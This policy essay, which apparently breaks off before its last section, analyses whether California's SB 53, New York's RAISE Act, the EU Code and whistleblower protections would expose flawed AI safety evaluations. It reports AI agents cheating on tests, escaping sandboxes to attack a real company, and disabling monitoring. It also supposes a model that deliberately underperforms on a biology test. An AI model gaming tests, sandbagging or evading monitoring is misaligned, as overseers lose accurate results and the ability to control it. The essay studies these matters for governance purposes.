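# Mandatory transparency reports and whistleblower protections as ways of bringing AI evaluation flaws to light

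## What can go wrong in an AI safety evaluation, and how outsiders learn of it

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them. For instance, they check whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it could break into a well-defended computer network on its own. These tests, called pre-deployment evaluations, examine a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before the developer releases the model or uses it widely inside the company. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections, and they publish some of the results in a document called a system card.

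AI safety tests are sometimes wrong, incomplete or misreported. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now call for published safety rules, reports on each new model and incident reports. California and the EU also protect staff who raise concerns. Whether these measures would expose a faulty test depends a good deal on how the test works and where it fails.

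### From a test score to a release decision

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. The Network brings together nine countries and the EU. The tester decides which ability to measure, chooses and words relevant questions, and decides how to mark the answers. Some tests are multiple choice, while others invite free answers, which a second AI model often marks against a written scheme. Software sends each question to the model, records the reply and passes it to the marker, and the final result is usually a percentage.

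That percentage depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to draw out a model's full ability by rewording instructions that it misreads, letting it reason for longer, or switching off the safeguards that make it refuse. Too little elicitation makes the model look less capable than it is. Careless elicitation can also make it look more capable than it is, because a tester who keeps adjusting prompts against the same questions may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. The Network therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and taking the reported score only from questions not used for tuning.

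A score becomes a safety finding when the developer compares it with a threshold. OpenAI (2026) describes its approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May to explain its practices under SB 53 and the EU Code. The document is a frontier AI framework, meaning a developer's published rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI sets in advance the level of performance that would suggest a model has reached a dangerous capability. The tests measure stand-ins for that capability, since testers won't have a model build an actual weapon. A low score on some of these tests helps OpenAI rule the capability out, but a high score does not establish that the model has it. Before reaching an overall judgment, OpenAI also weighs other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to extract dangerous help and more expensive tests by outside parties.

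A score that is too low is a more serious error than one that is too high, because it can end the inquiry. A score that is too high will probably lead to more testing, which may correct it. OpenAI guards against scores that are too low to some extent. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then unreleased. It ran more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, that the model met the threshold. But this kind of caution only helps when a score is high enough to cause concern.

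Developers set their own rules for what happens when a system reaches a threshold. OpenAI's rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical capabilities among others. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a system that reaches the "High" level must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

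The public learns about these evaluations through the system card. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the card can also serve as the transparency report that a developer must publish when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A card typically gives a percentage and some commentary, without the model's answers or the grades they received, so its readers have mostly summary figures. The Network advises testers to keep complete logs because such figures are not enough on their own.

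### Five kinds of flaw

An evaluation flaw is a fault in an AI safety test or in its reporting. These flaws fall into five kinds, and the examples here are hypothetical.

1. Wrong measurement: an AI agent finds the solution file that someone left in the test environment, copies it, and gets full marks.
2. Weak elicitation: testers reuse a prompt written for an older model, and the new model misunderstands what they want.
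3. Omitted or shortened test: with a launch date approaching, a developer gives outside testers four days in place of the planned four weeks.
4. Unsafe test environment: an agent told to attack a mock company network finds a way onto the internet and attacks a real one.
5. Misreported result: a system card presents as the model's ordinary score the share of questions it got right at least once in ten attempts.

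All of these problems are plausible. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the transcripts of its own past evaluations and reports, as other testers have, that AI agents can use their tools to cheat. The Network's examples include agents that look up benchmark answers online and agents that disable the checks their work has failed. Cheating raises scores, but a model can also score too low because the company or tester running it serves it in a compressed or badly configured form. The Network warns that the resulting change in behaviour is hard to detect from overall scores. Test environments can fail too. In July, agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In light of that incident, OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it no longer thinks a sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment in which such tests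 run, can contain a highly capable model by itself.

It is also often unclear when weak elicitation or a shortened test counts as a flaw rather than a reasonable saving of effort. Evaluators have to decide, for example, how many attempts a model should get and how many days of prompting are enough. Early in 2026, CAISI observed in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. Without an agreed standard, a developer can run a cursory test and describe it accurately without breaking any rule.

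### An invented example: the biology test

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The developer's framework allows release with ordinary safeguards if the model scores below 50% and requires stronger ones if it scores above. A fault in the test software cuts off the model's answers, and the grader marks many correct answers wrong. The model scores 30%, and the developer releases it and reports that score in the system card. Six weeks after release, someone notices the fault, fixes it and reruns the test, and the model scores 58%.

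Calculating a margin of error would not have revealed this problem. If the test has 100 questions, the usual 95% margin around a score of 30% is about 9 points either way, which puts the top of the range at 39%, well under the threshold. That margin accounts for luck in which questions the test happens to contain, but not for software that spoils answers throughout the test. The range around the rerun's score of 58% is roughly 48% to 68%, so the rerun does not quite prove that the model is over the threshold, but it does remove the developer's reason for treating the model as under it.

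Reading the transcripts would have exposed the fault in minutes, because an answer that stops mid-sentence is easy to spot. The Network recommends reading transcripts, particularly those of failed runs. It also advises outside testers to compare their results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. In this case, a tester who got 57% would be comparing it with the faulty 30% and might not know which score was wrong.

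Nobody in the example has lied on the day of release, because the card gives the number that the software produced and the developer believes it. If the developer leaves the card unchanged after the rerun, the wrong measurement also becomes a misreported result, and users still have a model with safeguards that the developer chose for a weaker model.

### How flaws come to light

The developer is best placed to find such a fault because it holds the logs, but it may have little reason to look at them again. OpenAI says it expects to detect safety incidents through automated monitoring, staff who escalate concerns, user complaints, and notice from regulators or the press. These are good ways to learn of an incident, but a wrong percentage in a published table would not trigger an alert or lead a user to complain.

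Outside testers can find flaws in a developer's safety evaluation by running their own tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024 and published in June 2025, makes the case for such testing. It distinguishes independent testers from contractors paid by the developer, and says the independent testers are more numerous, more varied and free of commercial ties. It also says that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw risks losing access to the model or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for this work.

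Some flaws in an AI safety evaluation may come to light only if an employee reports them. Outside testing cannot reveal that a developer skipped a test or reran one without disclosing it. Bommasani and colleagues note that many existing whistleblower protections concern violations of law, which leaves a gap because a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Whether an employee's report is a protected disclosure, one for which the law forbids retaliation, depends on who makes it, what it contains and who receives it.

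Third parties learn of a flaw when it harms them. In practice, this happens when a test environment is unsafe and a company finds an intruder in its systems, then traces it to somebody's evaluation. Nobody could trace an injury from the biology fault to a truncated answer, at least not until far too late. Journalists can make a flaw widely known, but they have no access to the logs either and mostly depend on someone in one of the other groups being willing to talk.

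### Why voluntary disclosure leaves gaps

The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. But it found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" for transparency and public protection, and that reporting therefore had to be mandatory and standardized. The statute gives no figures to support this finding, but the California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. They averaged 47% for disclosing information about risks and 31% for disclosing the measures taken against them.

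Those figures are now old, and they measure how much developers leave undisclosed more than whether their results are correct. A developer that published the faulty 30% result with full details of its method would have scored well on an index of this kind. The better argument for mandatory reporting is about incentives. A developer that gets the 58% result after release has to decide whether to publish an embarrassing fact that no outsider would notice was missing. Some developers do publish such results, but the public cannot tell how many don't.

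For pre-deployment testing, Bommasani and colleagues want to know how long outside testers had with a model, how much access they had, who paid them and what they were free to disclose. Readers need these details to judge how much assurance a test provides, because they may otherwise take its mere existence as a sign that the model is safe. Bommasani and colleagues say a recent incident showed the need for firmer norms, in which the research organisation Epoch tested OpenAI's o3 model on a set of mathematics problems called FrontierMath.

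Because developers can disclose only what they know, the report pairs published information with independent testing and protection for whistleblowers, under the motto "trust but verify". It answers the complaint that reporting is costly by arguing that companies already produce most of the information for internal use. That argument is persuasive for results a company already has, but less so for undiscovered flaws, because finding them would take new work.

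### Three instruments and four questions

| Instrument | Legal status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding state law | Governor approved it on 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law, not binding until it takes effect | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code for meeting binding duties under the EU AI Act | Duties under the Act apply since 2 August 2025; the European Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |

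A developer that declines to sign the EU Code must still show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. In New York, large developers must register with the state by the day the RAISE Act takes effect, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. There is no federal counterpart. Members of Congress have proposed compulsory audits, incident reports and pre-deployment evaluations, but none of the proposals has become law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California may go further, as the state has published recommendations for more AI safety legislation, Varona (2026) reported on 18 November in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

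A legal duty can miss an evaluation flaw at several points, and four questions locate them.

Must anyone look for the flaw? In the biology example somebody had to re-examine a test that had already given a welcome answer.

A duty to report only incidents that cause death or injury will not cover a wrong percentage in an evaluation's results, however much depended on that percentage.

A report's effect depends partly on who receives it. A state emergency office may not have the staff to recognise a faulty test, and a company manager may have reasons not to act on the report.

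A confidential report might lead an official to act but leave the public unaware of the flaw, so that everyone who relied on the 30% figure still believes it.

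## California's SB 53: published reports and incident reports

SB 53 added sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 to California's Business and Professions Code, which set duties for AI developers according to their size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, is a frontier developer. Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about four kinds of critical safety incident defined in the statute. A large frontier developer, one whose group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and disclose the findings of its catastrophic risk assessments.

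Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 also once included an audit requirement, due to start in 2030, but legislators removed it before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal among the changes legislators made to answer opponents. Several of the other changes bear directly on faulty tests.

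### The framework and the duty to follow it

A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten matters:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
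5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) from theft or tampering;
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes;
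10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Items 2 to 5 concern testing, but none covers whether the tests themselves are sound. A developer must describe how it sets a threshold and judges whether a model has reached it, but it need not describe who reads the transcripts, how it checks its test software, or what it will do if a published result turns out to be wrong. The statute also sets no standard for any of the ten descriptions. The Assembly committee explained that developers only have to set out whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A developer that rarely brings in outside testers could probably satisfy item 5 by describing that practice.

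Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas adequate regulation would require verified compliance. This is a little harsh, because a developer must also follow the framework it publishes, and a large developer that doesn't can face a civil penalty. That duty is at issue in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Before 2026, a company that breached its own safety policy might not have broken any law.

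The duty to comply is weak when a developer's commitments are vague. If a developer writes that two members of staff will read a sample of transcripts from every biology test, the Attorney General can find out whether they did. But if it writes only that it uses appropriate methods to ensure the quality of its tests, there is almost nothing to enforce. A company's lawyers will see this, so the duty to comply gives the company a reason to promise less.

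A developer may also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. In the invented biology example, the developer could respond to the rerun's 58% by raising its threshold from 50% to 60% and keeping its ordinary safeguards. SB 53 has no clause against this, but the developer would have to publish the new threshold and a reason for it, and an attentive reader might wonder why it changed so soon after a release.

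### The report on each model

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers only have to include basic facts unrelated to testing: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

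Large frontier developers must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results of those assessments, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model.

The California Legislature did not define "summary" or set a minimum level of detail. In the biology example, a sentence reporting a score of 30% against a threshold of 50% would arguably be enough. The developer need not publish the questions, the prompts, the number of attempts or any of the model's answers, even though the cut-off answers would have shown a reader that something was wrong. SB 53 also requires a summary of third-party involvement, but only of its "extent". A developer could meet this requirement by naming the testers and the subjects they covered, without the details of time, access and payment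 that Bommasani and colleagues asked for.

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Public safety can justify redactions in biology, since a detailed account of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Still, redaction is probably a smaller obstacle to finding flaws than the word "summaries" in the law, because a redaction leaves a visible gap and an explanation, while a developer can leave the same details out of a summary without mentioning that they exist.

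The transparency report does not cover models that a developer uses only internally, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Instead, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill required developers to publish these assessments, but legislators made them confidential. The public therefore has no right to see them in the months when a company's most capable model may be running only on its own computers.

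### Whether a wrong score is a false statement

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The original bill lacked this exception, so an honest mistake could have been a violation.

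On the day of release, the biology developer reports a score of 30%. It would be a poor defence to say that the software did produce that number, because readers take the figure as a measure of what the model knows, and the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones. The error is also material, because it put the model on the wrong side of the developer's own threshold. The developer therefore needs the exception and must meet both parts of it.

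The developer can easily show good faith because it believed the number, but reasonableness is harder to show. The Attorney General could argue that a developer that did not read the transcripts acted unreasonably, even if it was sincere. The developer could reply that there was no agreed standard, and cite CAISI. A court would probably excuse a subtle fault in the marking scheme, but it might not excuse a fault as visible as answers that stop mid-sentence.

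Six weeks later, the developer has rerun the test and knows the score was wrong, but the card is still on its website. Whether the developer is now breaking the law depends on when a company "makes" a statement.

On a narrow reading, the developer made its statement once, when it published the card. The wording of the exception supports this, since it covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable", which means a court should assess the statement as of publication. Elsewhere in the statute, where the California Legislature wanted developers to revise a document, it said so. Developers must publish a modified framework within 30 days and provide written updates to their summaries of internal-use risk "as appropriate". The Legislature also provided that a developer that learns more about an incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report. It included no similar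 provision for a transparency report whose figures turn out to be wrong, and a court could well treat that omission as deliberate.

On a broad reading, a company repeats the statements in a card to each new reader for as long as the card stays on its website, so a company that knows the card is wrong and leaves it up is no longer making those statements in good faith. SB 53 must be construed liberally to achieve its purposes, and the Legislature found that the public needs "timely and accurate information". Allowing a developer to keep displaying a safety score that its own staff have disproved seems hard to reconcile with that purpose.

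No court appears to have ruled on the point. The narrow reading fits the statute's words better, but the broad reading fits its aims better, so a cautious company would correct the card. Under either reading, if the developer cites the 30% figure after the rerun, say in the next model's system card or in a letter to a legislator, it makes a new statement that it knows to be false. The developer's safest course on the narrow reading is therefore to leave the old card uncorrected and never mention the score again.

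Even under the broad reading, the developer would not have to announce its mistake. It could comply with a ban on false statements by changing 30% to 58% on the website without telling anyone, and customers who read the card in the first six weeks would go on relying on the old figure. No clause clearly requires the developer to publish a correction while the model stays the same.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. In the biology example only the score has changed, which does not by itself trigger this duty. If the developer responds by adding stronger safeguards, the result might count as a substantially modified version, but item 6 of the framework lets the developer describe how it decides this. The developer must also comply with its framework, so if the framework requires stronger safeguards above 50%, the developer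 must apply them once it knows that the score is 58%, or face a penalty. That might well protect the public, but it does not require the developer to publish the corrected score. The confidential summaries for Cal OES cover risk from internal use, so they would not normally include a test of what customers might learn about weapons. A developer could, however, promise in its framework to correct published results, and that promise would then bind it.

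Only the Attorney General can sue for a violation. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Legislators lowered that maximum from $10 million. For a company that barely qualifies as a large frontier developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The cap applies to each violation, but the statute does not specify whether a false score that stays online for a year is one violation or many. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

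### Critical safety incidents

Even if a faulty test does not require a corrected report, it might still lead to an incident report. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Critical safety incident | Does it require actual harm? |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, where this "results in death or bodily injury" | Yes |
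| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Yes |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |

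The second row requires very large harm, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. In the first and third rows, one injury is enough, but property damage is not. A thief who copies a model's weights without hurting anyone has therefore not caused a critical safety incident. Neither has an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and wrecks another company's servers, unless the loss is large enough for the second row or the agent's deception brings it under the fourth. According to the Assembly committee, amendments to the bill narrowed some of the categories to events that actually result in harm.

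CalMatters calls the result a "high bar" and reports that Newsom has asked state agencies how to widen the duty to cover loss-of-control incidents. Its summary of the current law mentions only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. It omits the fourth kind of incident, the only one that could expose a faulty test before anyone is harmed.

The biology error, as described, does not qualify, because the software cut off the model's answers and the model deceived nobody. But suppose the model had recognised the test and answered wrongly on purpose, so that the developer would release it with light safeguards. This would be a deceptive technique against the developer. The exclusion for evaluations would not apply, since the developer designed the test to measure knowledge of biology, not to provoke deception. It is debatable whether a release threshold is one of the developer's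 "controls" and whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If both are true, the developer would have to report the incident, and the report would reveal that the published score was worthless.

A developer may test whether its model will lie to its overseers by giving it a reason to lie and watching what it does. If the model lies, the developer has no incident to report, because the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". The exclusion is sensible, as developers run such tests to find this behaviour, and a duty to report every instance would penalise those who look hardest. The results should still appear in the transparency report if the test formed part of an assessment of catastrophic risk under the framework. The exclusion is harder to apply when the model shows a different kind of deception from the one the test was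 designed to elicit, because it is unclear how broadly a developer may describe the behaviour it was looking for.

Events outside testing can raise the same difficulty. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent actually did this, it subverted the developer's monitoring outside any test. Under SB 53, the developer would still be the first to judge whether the agent used deception and whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

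A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended shortening the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

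Both periods start at discovery. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that the statute does not define "discover". A company might discover an incident when software raises an alert, when an engineer first suspects something, or when a committee agrees on what happened, and the first could come weeks before the last. A company with poor monitoring may never discover an incident, and then the period would never begin. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it identifies incidents, but does not set a minimum for how thoroughly it must look for them.

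### What Cal OES receives and what the public will see

The incident report form must cover the date, why the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer could complete it without attaching a transcript or naming a test. When Mondaq described the new duties, Cal OES had not yet released its official reporting system and offered contact details in the meantime. Cal OES now takes reports through an online portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers and members of the public can use the portal to report incidents confidentially, and large developers also use it to submit their summaries of internal-use risk.

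Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, and may review those from the public. It or the Attorney General may pass incident reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The statute doesn't require Cal OES to check an incident report against the developer's system card. Doing so would take staff who understand AI evaluations, and the office may be hiring some. Michael Chen, who helped write a report on implementing SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, has since joined Cal OES.

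The public cannot request incident reports or summaries of internal-use risk, because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act, under which people can normally request the records of state bodies. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This reasoning is persuasive for a report that describes an unrepaired security hole, but less so for a two-year-old report of a test that the developer has since fixed. The exemption has no time limit, so it covers both. CalMatters (2025) noted soon after the law passed that its transparency measures stop short of full public visibility. Because of the exemption, nobody outside government can learn from Cal OES whether OpenAI reported the agents that could disable its monitoring.

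From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The statute does not separately require Cal OES to post the report online.

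A report of this kind could help legislators see whether incidents are becoming more common, but it is much less useful for checking whether a particular system card is right. For the model that failed its biology test on purpose, the annual report might record one incident of deception at an unnamed developer, and people relying on the 30% score would have no way to connect that incident to the score. Few companies train models of this size, so Cal OES may have to remove even more detail to keep them anonymous. The annual report need not include the summaries of internal-use risk, because the duty covers only critical safety incidents.

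### Publication and enforcement since January 2026

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predates SB 53, best shows what a publication deadline might change. Google released the model, then its most capable, in March 2025 and described the release as experimental. It published the model card about three weeks later. Until then, people were using the model without any account of its safety tests.

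If SB 53 had been in force, and if Google had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, the card would have been due on the day of release. Labeling the model "experimental" would not have been enough to avoid this duty. The statute exempts a release to third parties whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have relied on that exemption, but the argument would be hard to sustain for a model that a company offers to the general public as its best. SB 53 sets a fixed date for the card and a penalty for missing it, instead of letting the company decide when it is due.

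SB 53 does less to change what system cards contain, since a thin card published on time may satisfy the duty to provide summaries. Evidence of what developers have done since January 2026 is scarce. No study appears to have compared release dates with publication dates across the industry, or checked system cards against the four required summaries. Some documents now refer to the statute, including OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026. The law may have only a modest effect on the largest companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules up to June 2026, found that the more ambitious state proposals failed and that those which became law mirror what the industry was already doing. Such a law mostly stops companies from doing less than before, and its value would be clearest if a company were tempted to skip a card.

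On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face, in the state's first big lawsuit over AI testing. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A violation of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that other laws forbid. Bonta's allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring, and that it failed to comply with its own internal policies, would also fit SB 53 well.

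The complaint also bears on how much incident reporting would have revealed. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 does not require developers to report a loss of control that injures nobody unless it meets the test for deception, so a developer could have dozens of such episodes without having to report any of them to Cal OES. He also alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, and that it has provided little beyond public material and redacted messages in response to his subpoenas. OpenAI disputes this account, and its spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified and that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's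 office.

Analysts disagree about how far SB 53 allows the state to check what developers publish. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report, describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

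The second account is closer to what the statute says. The Attorney General can investigate and sue, but no clause in SB 53 gives officials the right to routinely rerun tests or inspect a developer's logs. Developers must keep for five years what they redact from a published document, but this duty does not cover test transcripts that were never part of one. SB 53 would therefore not stop the developer in the biology example from deleting the cut-off answers, which are the best evidence that the 30% score was wrong.

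## California's whistleblower protections and the OpenAI staff who described rushed tests

California officials have no routine access to a developer's logs, so they will often depend on an employee to tell them that a safety test went wrong. OpenAI testers and staff described rushed tests to newspapers, mostly anonymously, in 2024 and again in 2025, before SB 53 existed. No law at the time required those tests. SB 53 now gives employees of frontier developers some protection when they report such problems, though less than these people would have needed.

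### The exit agreements and the letter of June 2024

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it, according to the extracts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox thought this equity was probably worth millions of dollars per person, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

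Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the clause and said he had not known about it. Vox then obtained company documents that carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. On 23 May, OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

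The fact that OpenAI never used the clause matters less than Altman suggested, because the threat deters employees while they are deciding whether to speak, when they cannot know that the company will hold back. Quartz reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had refused the agreement and given up his equity so that he could criticise the company openly.

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Four of the thirteen still worked at OpenAI, and none of those four gave a name. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough for them, because those protections focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

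1. to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money already earned;
2. to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
3. to let staff raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

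Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling the company reckless without offering many details. The criticism was fair, because the letter does not describe any tests, and its readers could not tell whether OpenAI had run its safety evaluations badly or well.

### Two accounts of hurried tests

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through tests for catastrophic risks to meet the May launch date that company leaders had set for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. The Post cited three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." The tests made up OpenAI's new preparedness protocol, and the launch was the protocol's first big trial. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

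A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests took place within a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators waiting in several cities. In April, he had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

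OpenAI says in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers also had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before release. This does not contradict the Post's story, since those testers worked on successive snapshots of a model that was still changing, while the preparedness team was waiting for the finished one. The one-week schedule limited the time for review as well as for tests. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

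Many of the employees dismayed by the rushed tests still expected GPT-4o to pass them. They objected to how OpenAI had treated its own protocol and did not claim that the model was dangerous, a distinction that matters a great deal under SB 53.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a second-hand account on the website of the security vendor JikGuard, adds that testers found worrying capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months. If that is right, a test lasting a few days could easily have missed them.

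The Financial Times also described two problems that a longer test period alone would not have solved. OpenAI had committed to testing whether someone could adapt its models for misuse, for example to help make biological weapons. Such tests involve fine-tuning the model, or training it further on specialised material, to learn what a determined expert could get out of it. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o on one biological task, and none for newer models.

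OpenAI was also testing checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that it then develops further. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. It said automation had made its tests more efficient, no standard requires fine-tuning, and it documents its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

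Nobody outside OpenAI could check the "nearly identical" claim, because only the company had both versions. An employee with access to both could have rerun the tests and compared the scores. Whistleblower protection may be most valuable for facts that only insiders can check.

### Two routes to protection

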